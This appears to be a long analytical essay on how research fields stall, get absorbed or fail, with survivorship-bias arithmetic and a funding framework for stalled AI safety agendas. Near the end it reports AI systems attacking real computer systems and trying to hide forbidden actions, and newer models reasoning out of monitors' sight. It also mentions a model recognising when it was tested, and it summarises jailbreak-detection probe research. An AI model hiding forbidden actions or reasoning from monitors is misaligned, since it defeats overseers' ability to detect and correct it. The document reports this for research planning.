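The findings also conflict on opposition from scientists. Such opposition is one of the two clearest differences in the ten-field dataset, and Muehlhauser considers it a plausible reason for molecular manufacturing's slow growth, but bioethics succeeded even though doctors resented it.

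Prototypes can also be misleading evidence about a field. Perceptron research had working machines in the early 1960s, so a coder would have answered "yes" to the question about prototypes. The technical fault that stopped the field appears only in its papers and in its researchers' memories.

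## How forgotten fields bias the evidence

Historians can reconstruct what stopped perceptron research because many of the people involved were still alive and willing to talk when neural networks became popular again. If a field never comes back, nobody may think to interview the people who worked in it. *Survivorship bias* is the error of drawing lessons from successes because the failures left few records.

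### A hundred imaginary fields

Suppose that 100 young fields start and 20 survive. A historian who studies only the survivors finds that 18 of them (90 per cent) had a charismatic founder and 16 (80 per cent) had a prototype, so the founder looks slightly more important. Then somebody recovers the records of the 80 failures. Of these, 68 (85 per cent) also had a charismatic founder, but only 16 (20 per cent) had a prototype:

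| Fields with | Survived | Failed | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charismatic founder | 18 | 68 | 18 ÷ 86 = 21% |
| No charismatic founder | 2 | 12 | 2 ÷ 14 = 14% |
| A prototype | 16 | 16 | 16 ÷ 32 = 50% |
| No prototype | 4 | 64 | 4 ÷ 68 = 6% |

A funder who knows nothing about a field should give it a 20 per cent chance of survival. Learning that it has a charismatic founder should raise that estimate only to 21 per cent, while learning that it has a prototype should raise it to 50 per cent.

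The historian could have seen the difference without finding all 80 failures. A random ten would typically include eight or nine with charismatic founders and two with prototypes. But with 20 survivors and only ten failures on file, the historian would greatly overestimate the odds of success, because two-thirds of the known fields would have survived, including 16 of the 18 with prototypes. Comparing survivors with a few typical failures can therefore help identify what matters, but it cannot show how often young fields succeed.

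### How failures disappear

A field that never settled on a name is hard to search for. Snodin and Kinniment considered using counts of papers to decide when a field had become self-sustaining, but gave up, partly because searches miss papers written before the terminology settles. Gracia gives an example from medicine. In July 2011 the PubMed database held eight papers on sofosbuvir, a drug that later cured most patients with hepatitis C, all using the code name PSI-7977. Automatic labelling had also attached the drug's name to 26 unrelated papers, because "SOF" is also an abbreviation for a fluid in which biologists grow embryos. People could sort this out later because the drug had become famous, but few would have had a reason to try if its developers had given up in 2011.

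Much of what historians know about the decline of cybernetics comes from Umpleby, a former president of a cybernetics society that still exists. A field without a society has nobody to preserve its membership lists and conference programmes, so a later researcher may be unable to tell whether it had 20 members or 200.

Librarians and indexers may file a failed field's papers under a later one. Gracia found that PubMed had applied a subject heading created in 2019 to articles from 2006. This helps readers who want the background to the newer subject, but it hides which field the researchers thought they were working in. Citations can also disappear, because scientists often stop citing the source of an idea once they take the idea for granted (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*).

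Finally, the winners of scientific disputes write most of the histories. Olazaran drew on sociologists who argue that once a dispute ends, the losers find it increasingly hard to make their case sound plausible, because new work keeps building on the winning view. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought textbooks add to the problem by presenting earlier scientists as if they had been working on today's questions. Neural network researchers eventually told their own version of the history, but only because their field revived.

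### Failures that people remember

People still remember cold fusion and polywater because the claims were bold and the collapse was public, but they forget small fields whose members gradually moved on to other work.

Remembering some kinds of failure more than others also biases the evidence. Suppose half of the 100 fields sought publicity early and it made no difference, so 10 of the 50 survived, as did 10 of the 50 quiet fields. Suppose also that people remember all the survivors, eight of the 40 failures that sought publicity, and only two of the 40 quiet failures. Of the fields people remember, 10 of the 18 that sought publicity survived (56 per cent), compared with 10 of the 12 quiet ones (83 per cent). Publicity looks harmful even though it had no effect.

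Muehlhauser suggests in Open Philanthropy's study that early publicity may have held back cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. But publicity is also part of the reason anyone knows about these fields, and fields that stalled without it may be missing from the evidence. Even the large biomedical study by Kang and colleagues favours conspicuous failures, since a subfield has to attract attention before it can suddenly lose it.

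### How the comparisons chose their cases

Muehlhauser found candidate fields in Open Philanthropy's earlier histories of philanthropy and in *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*, asked colleagues for suggestions and added fields he already knew about. He then looked more closely at those that resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016 and had good sources. This approach was sensible for a grantmaker that wanted usable lessons quickly, but a field that left few records was very unlikely to be among them.

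One of Muehlhauser's main conclusions is that the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, "often work". The cases show that these methods can work, but the cases are poor evidence of how often they do, because fellowships that led to nothing are unlikely to appear in an almanac of philanthropy.

Snodin and Kinniment preferred fields that were fairly large, recent and well defined, partly because data on them was easier to collect. They worked in English, mostly from Wikipedia and web searches. They had trouble identifying fields that had made some progress but never became self-sustaining, and the two they used probably reflect their contact with effective altruist, rationalist and futurist communities. Snodin suspects that fields people hear about in these communities are unusually ambitious and unusually likely to meet opposition from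 mainstream scientists.

Both studies also include Drexler's programme as a failure, under different names, so between them they have only three clear examples of stunted growth: that programme, cryonics and engineered negligible senescence. All three had very ambitious goals and faced opposition from scientists. Both studies suggest that such opposition is harmful, but the second adds only one new failure to the evidence.

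Eight of Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields became self-sustaining, but that share depends on how they chose the fields, so it is weak evidence of the odds for a new one. Snodin also estimated how long fields take to succeed, using the Kaplan–Meier method, which allows for cases whose outcome is still unknown. The estimates were an average of 31 years and a 90 per cent chance of success within 63 years. The method accounts for the two unfinished fields on the list, but it cannot correct for fields that were never listed, and Snodin warns against treating the figures as forecasts for a typical field.

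The choice of starting dates has a similar problem. Clean meat's 63 years begin in the 1950s, when Willem van Eelen is thought to have started working on it. His early efforts interest people today because clean meat later attracted laboratories and companies. Other people must have worked alone in the 1950s on technologies that went nowhere, and they would be much harder to find.

Studies based on publication records avoid some of these problems, but a field still needs a label to be included. Singh and colleagues traced subject labels that authors chose from a list when they submitted a preprint, and the study's ten-year minimum excluded short-lived fields. *The laws of the evolution of research fields* (2018) traced just three fields (the microbiome, evolutionary robotics and astrobiology) by searching a database for their names. All three names had lasted, and three such cases are too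 few to establish a law.

### Listing fields at birth

Medical researchers avoid survivorship bias by recruiting patients when they fall ill and following all of them, including those who die. A similar *cohort study* of research fields would list young fields before anyone knew which would succeed, then track every one.

New journals are one possible source for the list. *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* used them to spot emerging topics such as sleep research in the 1990s. But journals tend to arrive late. Artificial life had its first workshop in 1987 and its journal in 1993, so a field that lasted only five years might never have had a journal. Funding calls can come even later. The first American call for quantum computing came only as the field became self-sustaining.

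Workshops probably offer the earliest usable record of a new field. A list of young fields should include one-off workshops as well as series, because a series has already continued past its first meeting. Researchers could start with every first workshop on a new subject in a given year, then add new journals and funding calls to catch fields that started in other ways.

Researchers would need to define survival in advance and track a field's people as well as its name, in case it was renamed or joined another field. Whoever records each field's traits should use documents written at the time and should not know how the field turned out. Gracia, who developed a tool for detecting emerging topics, describes how easily hindsight gets in. A revision of the tool seemed to work well on past data until Gracia noticed that it was judging topics from 2021 using publication counts up to 2025. Without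 the later counts, its performance fell sharply.

Gracia now commits to lists of topics in advance, with a digital timestamp that would expose later changes and fixed rules for judging them in 2029 and 2030. Gracia's company owns the tool and has not published how it works, but anyone could use the same procedure for a list of young fields. This would be useful because Gracia found no commercial or public forecaster of emerging topics that publishes assessments of its own past lists.

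The drawback is that if fields take a median of 18 years to become self-sustaining, a cohort that starts in 2026 would not give a clear answer until the mid-2040s. A faster option is to build the list from conference programmes and grant announcements of the 1980s and 1990s, as long as the researchers include every field that meets their rules, whether or not they have heard of it.

### The nearest existing studies

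The closest existing cohorts follow topics and ideas, which are smaller than fields. Lu, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics*, took subject headings that PubMed's indexers introduced between 2001 and 2010 and followed them to the end of 2019. They counted a topic as having emerged if at least 25 articles carried its heading in any one year:

| What happened by 2019 | Topics | Share |
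|---|---|---|
| Emerged and stayed up | 315 | 24.6% |
| Emerged, then fell below 25 articles for two years in a row | 101 | 7.9% |
| Emerged, fell in this way, then reached 25 again | 68 | 5.3% |
| Had not emerged | 795 | 62.2% |

The last figure is not a failure rate, because Lu and colleagues set the threshold at about the level that only the busiest quarter of topics reached on average, so most topics were bound to miss it. What happened after topics emerged is more informative. About 65 per cent of them did not fall afterwards, and 68 of the 169 that did fall later recovered. Anyone who stopped watching at the low point would have counted those 68 as failures.

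This cohort also gives an incomplete picture of failed fields. Indexers had added 6,195 headings in those years, and Lu and colleagues kept 1,279. They reasonably excluded new names for old concepts, but they also excluded headings that the indexers had since deleted, which may have included some of the clearest failures. Indexers add a heading only after a concept has appeared in the literature, so ideas that vanished quickly never got one. About four-fifths of the topics were chemicals, drugs or organisms, and a little-studied enzyme is very different from a failed research field.

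A cohort can also mislead if researchers record traits too late. Topics with at least one clinical trial had about nine times the odds of ending up in the most popular quarter. But for more than 40 per cent of these topics, the first trial appeared at least five years after the topic's heading did. Popular topics also have more papers, any of which might be a trial. When Lu and colleagues limited their model to information from a topic's first year, it identified only 38 per cent of the topics that later became most popular, compared with 71 per cent when it used six years of information.

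Cheng and colleagues followed a much larger cohort, 56,540 words and phrases that first appeared between 1993 and 2016, through millions of articles. Very few spread widely, although the most successful appeared in 4,703 articles in a single year. Ideas did better when researchers who had not worked together took them up. The team could not always tell from the data whether a phrase was really new in 1993, and the most recent ideas had not had time to spread, but the results held with different starting years. Although the study was designed to include failures, the team chose successful ideas for the paper's table of examples, such as "smartphone", "dark energy" and "crispr", so readers still see mostly survivors.

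The starting year also matters. In Gracia's PubMed data, 3.6 per cent of topics tracked from 2017 shrank sharply within three years, compared with 15.8 per cent of those tracked from 2022, partly because research on COVID-19 surged and then declined. Prior selection matters even more. About 22 per cent of the candidates that Gracia's tool had already shortlisted for closer ranking grew fast enough to count as successes, compared with 1.4 per cent of all topics. A cohort of young fields chosen because they seemed promising would have an inflated success rate for the same reason.

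Any list based on early publications would miss some successes. *BackTrend* (2026) looked for early signs of 25 topics that are now well established and found none for seven of them. Very brief failures are easy to miss too. According to *Paper Espresso* (2026), AI research topics typically take eight months to peak and then lose half their share of papers within a month. These figures cover only topics with at least 15 papers and four months of activity, so they leave out topics that faded sooner.

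Even a complete list of stalled or dissolved fields would need careful reading. *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (2024) traced 435 small research areas connected with explainable AI, the study of how to make AI systems' decisions understandable. One area, on regression models, dissolved as papers on many other topics cited its work. An automatic count would record the area as dead, although researchers were using its results more widely than before.

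## Telling absorption from failure

Cybernetics would look dead in an automatic count because its departments closed and its society shrank, much as they would have if nobody had thought the work worth continuing. To tell absorption from failure, a historian must find out what happened to the field's ideas, question, people and knowledge.

### Four tests

One way to tell whether a field was absorbed or failed is to look for its ideas in current textbooks, software and machines, and in the wording of recent papers. An idea counts as used even if the people who use it have never heard of the field.

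One test is whether anyone still pursues the field's original question. A historian can write down the question as the founders put it, then look for it in current grant programmes, calls for papers and the stated aims of articles. A technique can outlive the question that led to it. For example, engineers used Bernard Widrow's learning rule in telephone equipment when hardly anyone in AI was trying to train a network with several layers.

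*Did its people find posts where they could continue the work?* CVs and lists of doctoral students show where people went, and later publications show whether they kept working on the subject. The neural network group at SRI survived by learning LISP and building a robot, but it gave up neural networks. Partial lists can mislead because they favour people who stayed visible. Umpleby, for example, names five graduates of von Foerster's laboratory, including himself.

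One sign that a field was absorbed is that later researchers learned its results instead of having to rediscover them. Syllabuses and textbooks show what people taught. If someone rediscovers a result ten years after its publication, the earlier work has probably dropped out of teaching. Two groups that find the same result in the same year may simply be working on a popular problem.

### When nobody cites the source

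Citations to a field's work can fall because its ideas have succeeded, so a falling count doesn't always mean that people have stopped using them. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton called this *obliteration by incorporation*. An idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing its source, as when physicists write about general relativity without citing Einstein's 1915 paper. Calhoun (2010), in *Robert K. Merton*, points out that the same process has obscured Merton's own influence on sociology.

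Citations to an idea's source can fall whether use of the idea is growing or shrinking. Suppose two ideas are each used in 100 papers a year, 80 of which cite the source. Twenty years later, 500 papers a year use the first idea and 60 use the second, but each source is cited by 50 papers a year.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched the full text of physics papers for 343 topics whose names point clearly to a founding paper. They counted a mention of the topic without a reference to the founding paper as a "hidden citation", and found about one on average for every explicit citation. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for each explicit one. The more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its founding paper.

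The share of articles that use an idea without crediting its source depends on what counts as credit. McCain (2012), in *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, studied 1,040 articles that mention evolutionarily stable strategies, a concept from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Once such a strategy is common in a population, a rare alternative cannot displace it. In 2002, 62 per cent of the articles did not cite Maynard Smith's main publications on the subject. The share was lower when McCain looked at the sentences that mention the concept and counted citations to other people's work as credit.

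A low citation count is therefore weak evidence that a field has failed. But supporters of any vanished field can claim that its ideas are now too familiar to cite. Meng and colleagues' data suggest a way to check such claims. In three of the four topics they examined most closely, about 60 per cent of the papers with a hidden citation cited another paper that did cite the original. For randomly chosen references, the share was negligible. If later work descends from a field, following its references back a step or two should often lead to that field's papers.

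This method works only for ideas with distinctive names. "Requisite variety" probably qualifies, but "feedback" is too general to trace to one source, so the method would miss the most widely used idea in cybernetics.

### The verdicts

Perceptron research appears here as it stood in 1975, because it later revived:

| Field | Ideas in use? | Question pursued? | Posts to continue in? | Knowledge passed on? | Verdict |
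|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Yes, mostly under other names | In parts, by separate fields | Yes in engineering and computing, few elsewhere | Partly; some reinvention | Absorbed, with losses |
| Perceptron research | Yes, in signal processing | By a few people, mostly outside AI | Mostly for other work | Poorly | Dormant |
| Molecular manufacturing | Protein design thrives but grew up separately | By a few people | Little evidence | In print, but few chemists use it | Not absorbed; its name went to other work |
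| Artificial life | Yes, including in biology | Yes | Enough to keep the field going | Yes, but without an agreed syllabus | Still a separate field |
| Machine ethics | Similar ideas, perhaps reached independently | Yes, largely in AI alignment | Many already had posts in older fields | Little sign of it | Its question moved; most of its methods did not |

### Did cybernetics succeed by spreading?

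Dubberly and Pangaro, in an essay on design and the counterculture, describe cybernetics as "at once everywhere and nowhere". They see its lack of a home as one effect of a successful multidisciplinary approach. Some of this spread can be traced through design. Christopher Alexander's 1964 book on architectural design repeatedly refers to Ashby's *Design for a Brain*. Charles Owen, who taught design in Chicago, obtained Alexander's computer programs, and Alexander's work became the basis of courses that ran for more than thirty years. Much of what Wiener would have called cybernetics now counts as AI, according to *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2016).

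The statistician Cosma Shalizi was more critical in the online notebook *Cybernetics* (1996). He agreed that a lot of good science had been done under the name, but thought cybernetics was not a coherent field. He argued that a general theory of machines turns into the existing mathematics of dynamics or computation. A theory of communication and control has to cover animals, machines and societies, which work quite differently in detail. They share only very general features, such as the need for an information channel, and Shalizi thought specialists already knew about these. He gave the example of *Spikes*, a book on how nerve cells carry information, which he wrote would once have been a masterwork of biological cybernetics but is now "just good neuroscience".

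Umpleby's complaint that complexity researchers reinvented cybernetics is hard to reconcile with this, since people who already know an idea don't need to reinvent it. In 2021 Shalizi called his earlier judgement "a little harsh" and said he had been too optimistic in assuming that people had absorbed ideas like the need for a working feedback channel wherever these were useful. He thus conceded that cyberneticians' knowledge had not reached everyone who needed it, but not that a deeper general theory remained to be found.

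Builders of AI agents may be a recent example of such people. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* that engineers assembled the main parts of these systems by trial and error when cybernetics could have guided them. A common fault is for an agent to see its code fail a test and then produce the same plan again. The remedy is to put the agent inside a program that runs the tests after every edit and rejects further edits until the agent has diagnosed the failure. A cybernetician would recognise this as closing a feedback loop. However, it is easier to match the old laws of cybernetics to existing practice than to show that they would have saved anyone time.

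The history of one theorem is better evidence, because later researchers cite it and say what was wrong with it. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant, a graduate of the Illinois laboratory, claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (2025) explains that they proved something weaker. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same situation in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed set of responses as a model. But a regulator could meet the condition by responding to every situation in the same way, and its responses would then reveal nothing about the environment. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says that the work inspired many, but that its premises are doubtful in real settings.

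The 2025 paper on general agents proves a result closer to the original claim. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, it must have learned an accurate model of its environment, meaning the probability that each action leads from one state to another. An algorithm can recover this model just by observing what the agent chooses when given different goals. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need such a model. The proof uses tools from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, so a question from cybernetics benefited from moving to a field with better methods.

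Scattering the question may also have hidden a conflict. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes two traditions that descend from Ashby and seem to have reached opposite conclusions. Control theorists took up the idea that a regulator needs an internal model, while artificial life researchers built agents that apparently managed without one. The paper reconciles the two by changing what counts as a model. It proves that whenever an agent regulates something successfully, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that it updates as new information comes in. Those beliefs may be trivial, which accounts for the agents that seem to have no model. This reconciliation came 55 years after the original theorem, and a field that taught both traditions might have noticed the conflict sooner.

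In *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review of Kline's history in Issues in Science and Technology, David Auerbach argues that information theory outlasted cybernetics because Shannon ignored meaning and produced mathematics that works in any context. Cybernetics had no comparable set of equations. Auerbach also thinks deep learning's success at Go vindicates Wiener's view of minds as embodied creatures in an environment, which is less convincing because a Go program has no body.

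Cybernetics did worst at establishing academic posts. Schramm (2005), in *Genese und „Verschwinden“ der Kybernetik*, thinks it had a core programme but failed to secure its own professorships and departments. The new ANU School of Cybernetics in Canberra graduated its first two doctoral students only in 2026, according to its *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026).

On balance, cybernetics was absorbed. Shalizi is probably right that a general science of control had little left to discover, and Umpleby is right that universities stopped teaching its existing results. A standard course in other departments might have prevented much of the reinvention, even without a separate discipline.

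### The other contested cases

Engineers did not take up the problem of training several layers, although their use of Widrow's rule might make perceptron research look like another case of absorption. They could cancel echoes on a telephone line without solving that problem, so it was left to a few people working mostly alone, who therefore kept rediscovering the solution. In *backstory of backpropagation*, Liu notes that Seppo Linnainmaa has a claim to priority from a 1970 master's thesis, written in Finnish and never published, but concludes that he has "priority but no paternity" because the thesis had no influence on neural network research.

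Liu also points out that control theorists in the 1950s had a close relative of backpropagation, the adjoint method, and needed only to generalise it slightly. If cybernetics had held together, somebody might have applied the method to neural networks. This is far from certain, because Widrow, an electrical engineer close to control theory, did not make the connection. The method also needs units that respond smoothly, and Rosenblatt's switched abruptly.

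Molecular manufacturing is better classed as a failure than as a case of absorption. The best argument for absorption is that chemists now design proteins, as Drexler proposed in 1981, but biologists and chemists developed protein design for their own reasons. Drexler's correct prediction does not show that their work grew out of his. The case for absorption would be stronger if references led from the main protein design papers back to Drexler. The assembler would still count as a failure, because no neighbouring field has taken it up.

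Machine ethics is harder to classify as absorbed or failed. Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 work links the field's question directly to AI alignment, but alignment researchers took their later techniques from machine learning. The loss of the field's own methods has probably mattered little so far, since a rule that covers 18 medical cases would be little help in training a language model.

### Does losing the name matter?

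Merton regarded the use of an idea without citation as the highest form of acknowledgement, and there is a good case for not regretting the loss of a field whose ideas everyone uses. Wiener's successors found secure positions in engineering departments. A separate field also has to pay for its own journal and meetings, and its members can end up talking mainly to one another, as may have happened in machine ethics.

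The case for keeping a separate identity is that it gives people a reason to work on the field's original question. A host field hires and promotes people for solving its own problems. A newcomer who brings a useful technique will do well there, but may have to give up the question that led to the technique. Learning theorists who hire someone from agent foundations, for example, may have little reason to reward work on agents that face exact copies of themselves. Work on such a question can end without anyone deciding to abandon it, as each person makes a sensible career choice.

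When a field stalls or dissolves, something is lost if its question is still open, somebody needs the answer and no other field rewards people for finding it. In 1970, the question of how to train neural networks with several layers met all three conditions. Nobody had shown that such training was impossible, networks were of limited use without it, and no other field rewarded people for working it out.

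Other questions are right to drop, because researchers have answered them or found that they rest on a false claim, as with polywater. A question can also break up into smaller ones whose answers have little in common, which is roughly what Shalizi thinks happened to the general theory of control. Drexler's assembler fits neither group neatly. Nobody has proved it impossible, but a chemist without a promising next experiment can reasonably work on something else.

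One way to judge whether a host field still values a question is by how it treats people who offer answers. When Paul Werbos proposed a way to train neural networks with several layers in the early 1970s, Minsky was discouraging and Werbos's thesis committee wanted a different application. Conant and Ashby's question has been received better. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats their theorem as the classical statement of its problem and builds on the recent proofs. It studies what an agent must remember when it isn't told which task or environment it faces.

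## When to rescue or wind down a stalled AI safety agenda

When a research agenda (a narrower programme within a field) stalls, its funder can expand it by paying for more people and projects, give it a small grant just to preserve its people and knowledge, merge it into a stronger programme, or wind it down. In 1970 a small grant could have kept a few people working on how to train neural networks with several layers, a problem that proved solvable. But nobody knew that at the time, and no funder can afford to fund work on every open question.

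### A rule for keep-alive funding

A funder who stops paying for an agenda saves money now, but may later have to rebuild it with people who have never worked on it. This suggests funding the agenda for another year if the cost of doing so is less than the cost of restarting it from nothing multiplied by the chance that it becomes productive that year.

Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a small team costs $0.6 million a year and restarting the work after closing it would cost $8 million. If the chance of needing a restart in any given year is 5 per cent, keeping the team saves an expected 0.05 × $8 million = $0.4 million a year. That is less than the team costs, so the funder should stop. At 10 per cent, the expected saving is $0.8 million, so the funder should keep paying. The break-even chance is 7.5 per cent.

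The rule assumes that a restart would be worth its cost. If the productive agenda would be worth only $5 million, nobody should spend $8 million to restart it, and a funder who lets it lapse loses at most $5 million. At 10 per cent, keeping it alive then gains $0.5 million a year, less than it costs.

A funder who looks only one year ahead may wind down an agenda worth keeping. Suppose an agenda needs a dataset that will appear in the third year, so its chance of success is zero for two years and 30 per cent in the third. Neither of the first two years is worth funding on its own, but all three together cost $1.8 million and save an expected $2.4 million, so the funder should pay for all three.

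The chance of success is the hardest number to estimate. Snodin's data on ten technology fields suggest a rough starting point of 3 per cent a year, since the fields spent a combined 259 years without being self-sustaining and eight of them eventually became so. At that rate, if a restart cost $8 million, a keep-alive grant would be worth at most about $250,000 a year. The sample favours successful fields, so 3 per cent is too high for a typical one, but an agenda can become productive long before it can support itself.

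Short AI timelines, meaning forecasts that AI will soon match or surpass people at most work, weaken the case for waiting. An agenda with a 10 per cent chance each year of becoming productive has a 65 per cent chance of doing so within ten years, but only 27 per cent within three. Developers also need time to use the results. If that takes two years and only four remain, a breakthrough at the end of the third year comes too late. But restarting an agenda takes time as well as money, so short timelines also make an existing team more valuable if it could help at short notice.

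### What interruptions cost

Economists have studied two things that make a stalled field hard to restart, the loss of people when funding stops and the money needed to attract others. Wei Yang Tham and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, followed staff in American laboratories whose National Institutes of Health grants were renewed late. In laboratories that relied on a single major grant, a gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a worker no longer had a job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 per cent. About half of those affected seem to have left the country permanently, so a short gap can do lasting damage.

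*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used the same agency's funding offers for research on chosen topics to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change subjects. On average, scientists needed large sums to move even slightly from their usual subjects. Myers also found that the extra cost may be worthwhile, because targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists.

Both studies concern biomedicine, where researchers often need laboratories and staff. A theoretical agenda needs less equipment, so it may be cheaper to restart. But if only three people understand it, losing one of them could harm it more than losing a technician harms a large laboratory.

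### Signs for each choice

A funder first needs to know whether the agenda has stalled mainly for lack of money or lack of ideas. One way to find out is to ask the researchers what they would do with twice the budget. If they describe particular experiments or name people they would hire, money may be holding them back. If they can only say that they would think about the problem for longer, a larger budget is unlikely to help.

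Outsiders' use of an agenda's work is harder to fake than enthusiasm within the group. A missing tool or dataset is a good reason to wait only if someone is building it. An agenda whose methods exist mainly in its members' heads will take more work to restart than one with good papers and working code.

| Choice | Main obstacle | Use by outsiders | Missing tool or dataset | Written knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
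| Expand | Money | Growing | Already available | Enough to train newcomers |
| Keep alive | A tool or idea that may arrive | Little so far | Likely within a few years | Important parts exist only in people's heads |
| Merge | The group is too small to continue alone | A stronger team wants the methods | The stronger team has it | Members can pass it on by working together |
| Wind down | No promising next step | None, after a fair trial | Nobody is building it | Complete, or a final grant could complete it |

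Agent foundations, which has stalled but still trains newcomers, fits the keep-alive row best because it lacks concepts more than proofs. The signs usually conflict, and a funder may reasonably make different choices for different parts of an agenda.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stepped back from research on sparse autoencoders, then one of the most popular methods for studying what happens inside AI models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each feature would match one concept the model uses.

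Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), who were on the team, reasoned that if the method was on the way to explaining models, it should already make some practical task easier. They chose detecting users with harmful intentions, including those who disguise a request with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a probe that used only a few features to work best on unfamiliar jailbreaks, since it would have fewer chances to learn irrelevant patterns.

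Instead, an ordinary probe that read the raw activations was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a handful of features also did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt, but got worse on new ones. The team suspected that its autoencoders had seen too few conversations and retrained them on some, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One feature responded to question marks, and it separated harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such clues before comparing the autoencoders with the ordinary probe, and this helped the probe too. The test therefore understated what the autoencoders could do, although the team thought it could have found the clues without them.

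Smith and colleagues did not think this experiment alone justified the change. They also cited failures on other tasks, such as steering models and making them forget information. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also supported the change, finding that simpler methods could match several apparent successes. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote that paper and also belonged to the DeepMind team, so the two results are not fully independent.

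Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment had tested. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not produce better probes, so some of the failures should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general and not only of autoencoders. He also thought researchers had often chosen tasks where interpretability had little chance of being useful. This objection is fair for the harmful-intent test but weaker against the team's broader point that a major advance should not have needed such a long search for good uses.

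Later evidence mostly supports the team's decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and found that they recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations, but researchers can't run the same test on a real model because they don't know its true features.

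DeepMind's decision was closer to keeping the agenda alive than to winding it down. The team wrote that it was not committing to giving up on autoencoders and might return to them if someone made significant progress on their main faults or found an important and tractable direction. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider change, in which Nanda and colleagues had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems they could help solve directly, and would measure progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited as an influential example Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

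### The return of the neuron

Before autoencoders became popular, interpretability researchers studied individual neurons, the basic units of a network. They largely gave up because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. If so, researchers would have to separate the concepts first, which autoencoders were meant to do.

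Nick Cammarata, who worked on the early studies and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers misread the evidence. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames the confusing neurons in an early image model on faults in the model's design and on weak tools. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret. Preliminary checks suggest that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model.

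Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply, praised the work but noted that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to models whose designs are secret. If Cammarata is right, researchers set aside a workable approach partly because of a single published example of one concept apparently spreading into unrelated neurons. Cammarata never saw a second example, and a funder in 2020 could have asked for one before accepting that the approach had failed.

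### Decisions made inside companies

OpenAI's Superalignment team closed for reasons largely unrelated to its results. The company announced the team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. That December it published experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's imperfect answers and often outperformed it.

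Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work across its research. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share.

OpenAI described the change as a merger. A merger preserves an agenda if someone in the new structure is responsible for the original question and has the people and budget to pursue it. Both leaders had left OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to work on similar problems, so the agenda continued, partly at a competitor.

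Anthropic recently kept its interpretability team but gave it different work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of those mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods that translate internal activity into text were making progress.

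Lindsey also gave reasons that would apply even if the old agenda had been going well. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. The old agenda had become less urgent than other work the same people could do.

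DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams, two of the best known, both moved away from full explanations within about two years. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but if every team responds to the same immediate needs, the long-term question may lose most of its researchers without anyone deciding that it should. An independent funder could watch for this, since a small grant for an ambitious approach is more useful when the large teams have left it.

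### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money from the founders and executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It supported AI safety, among other causes, and by September it had committed about $160 million. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants.

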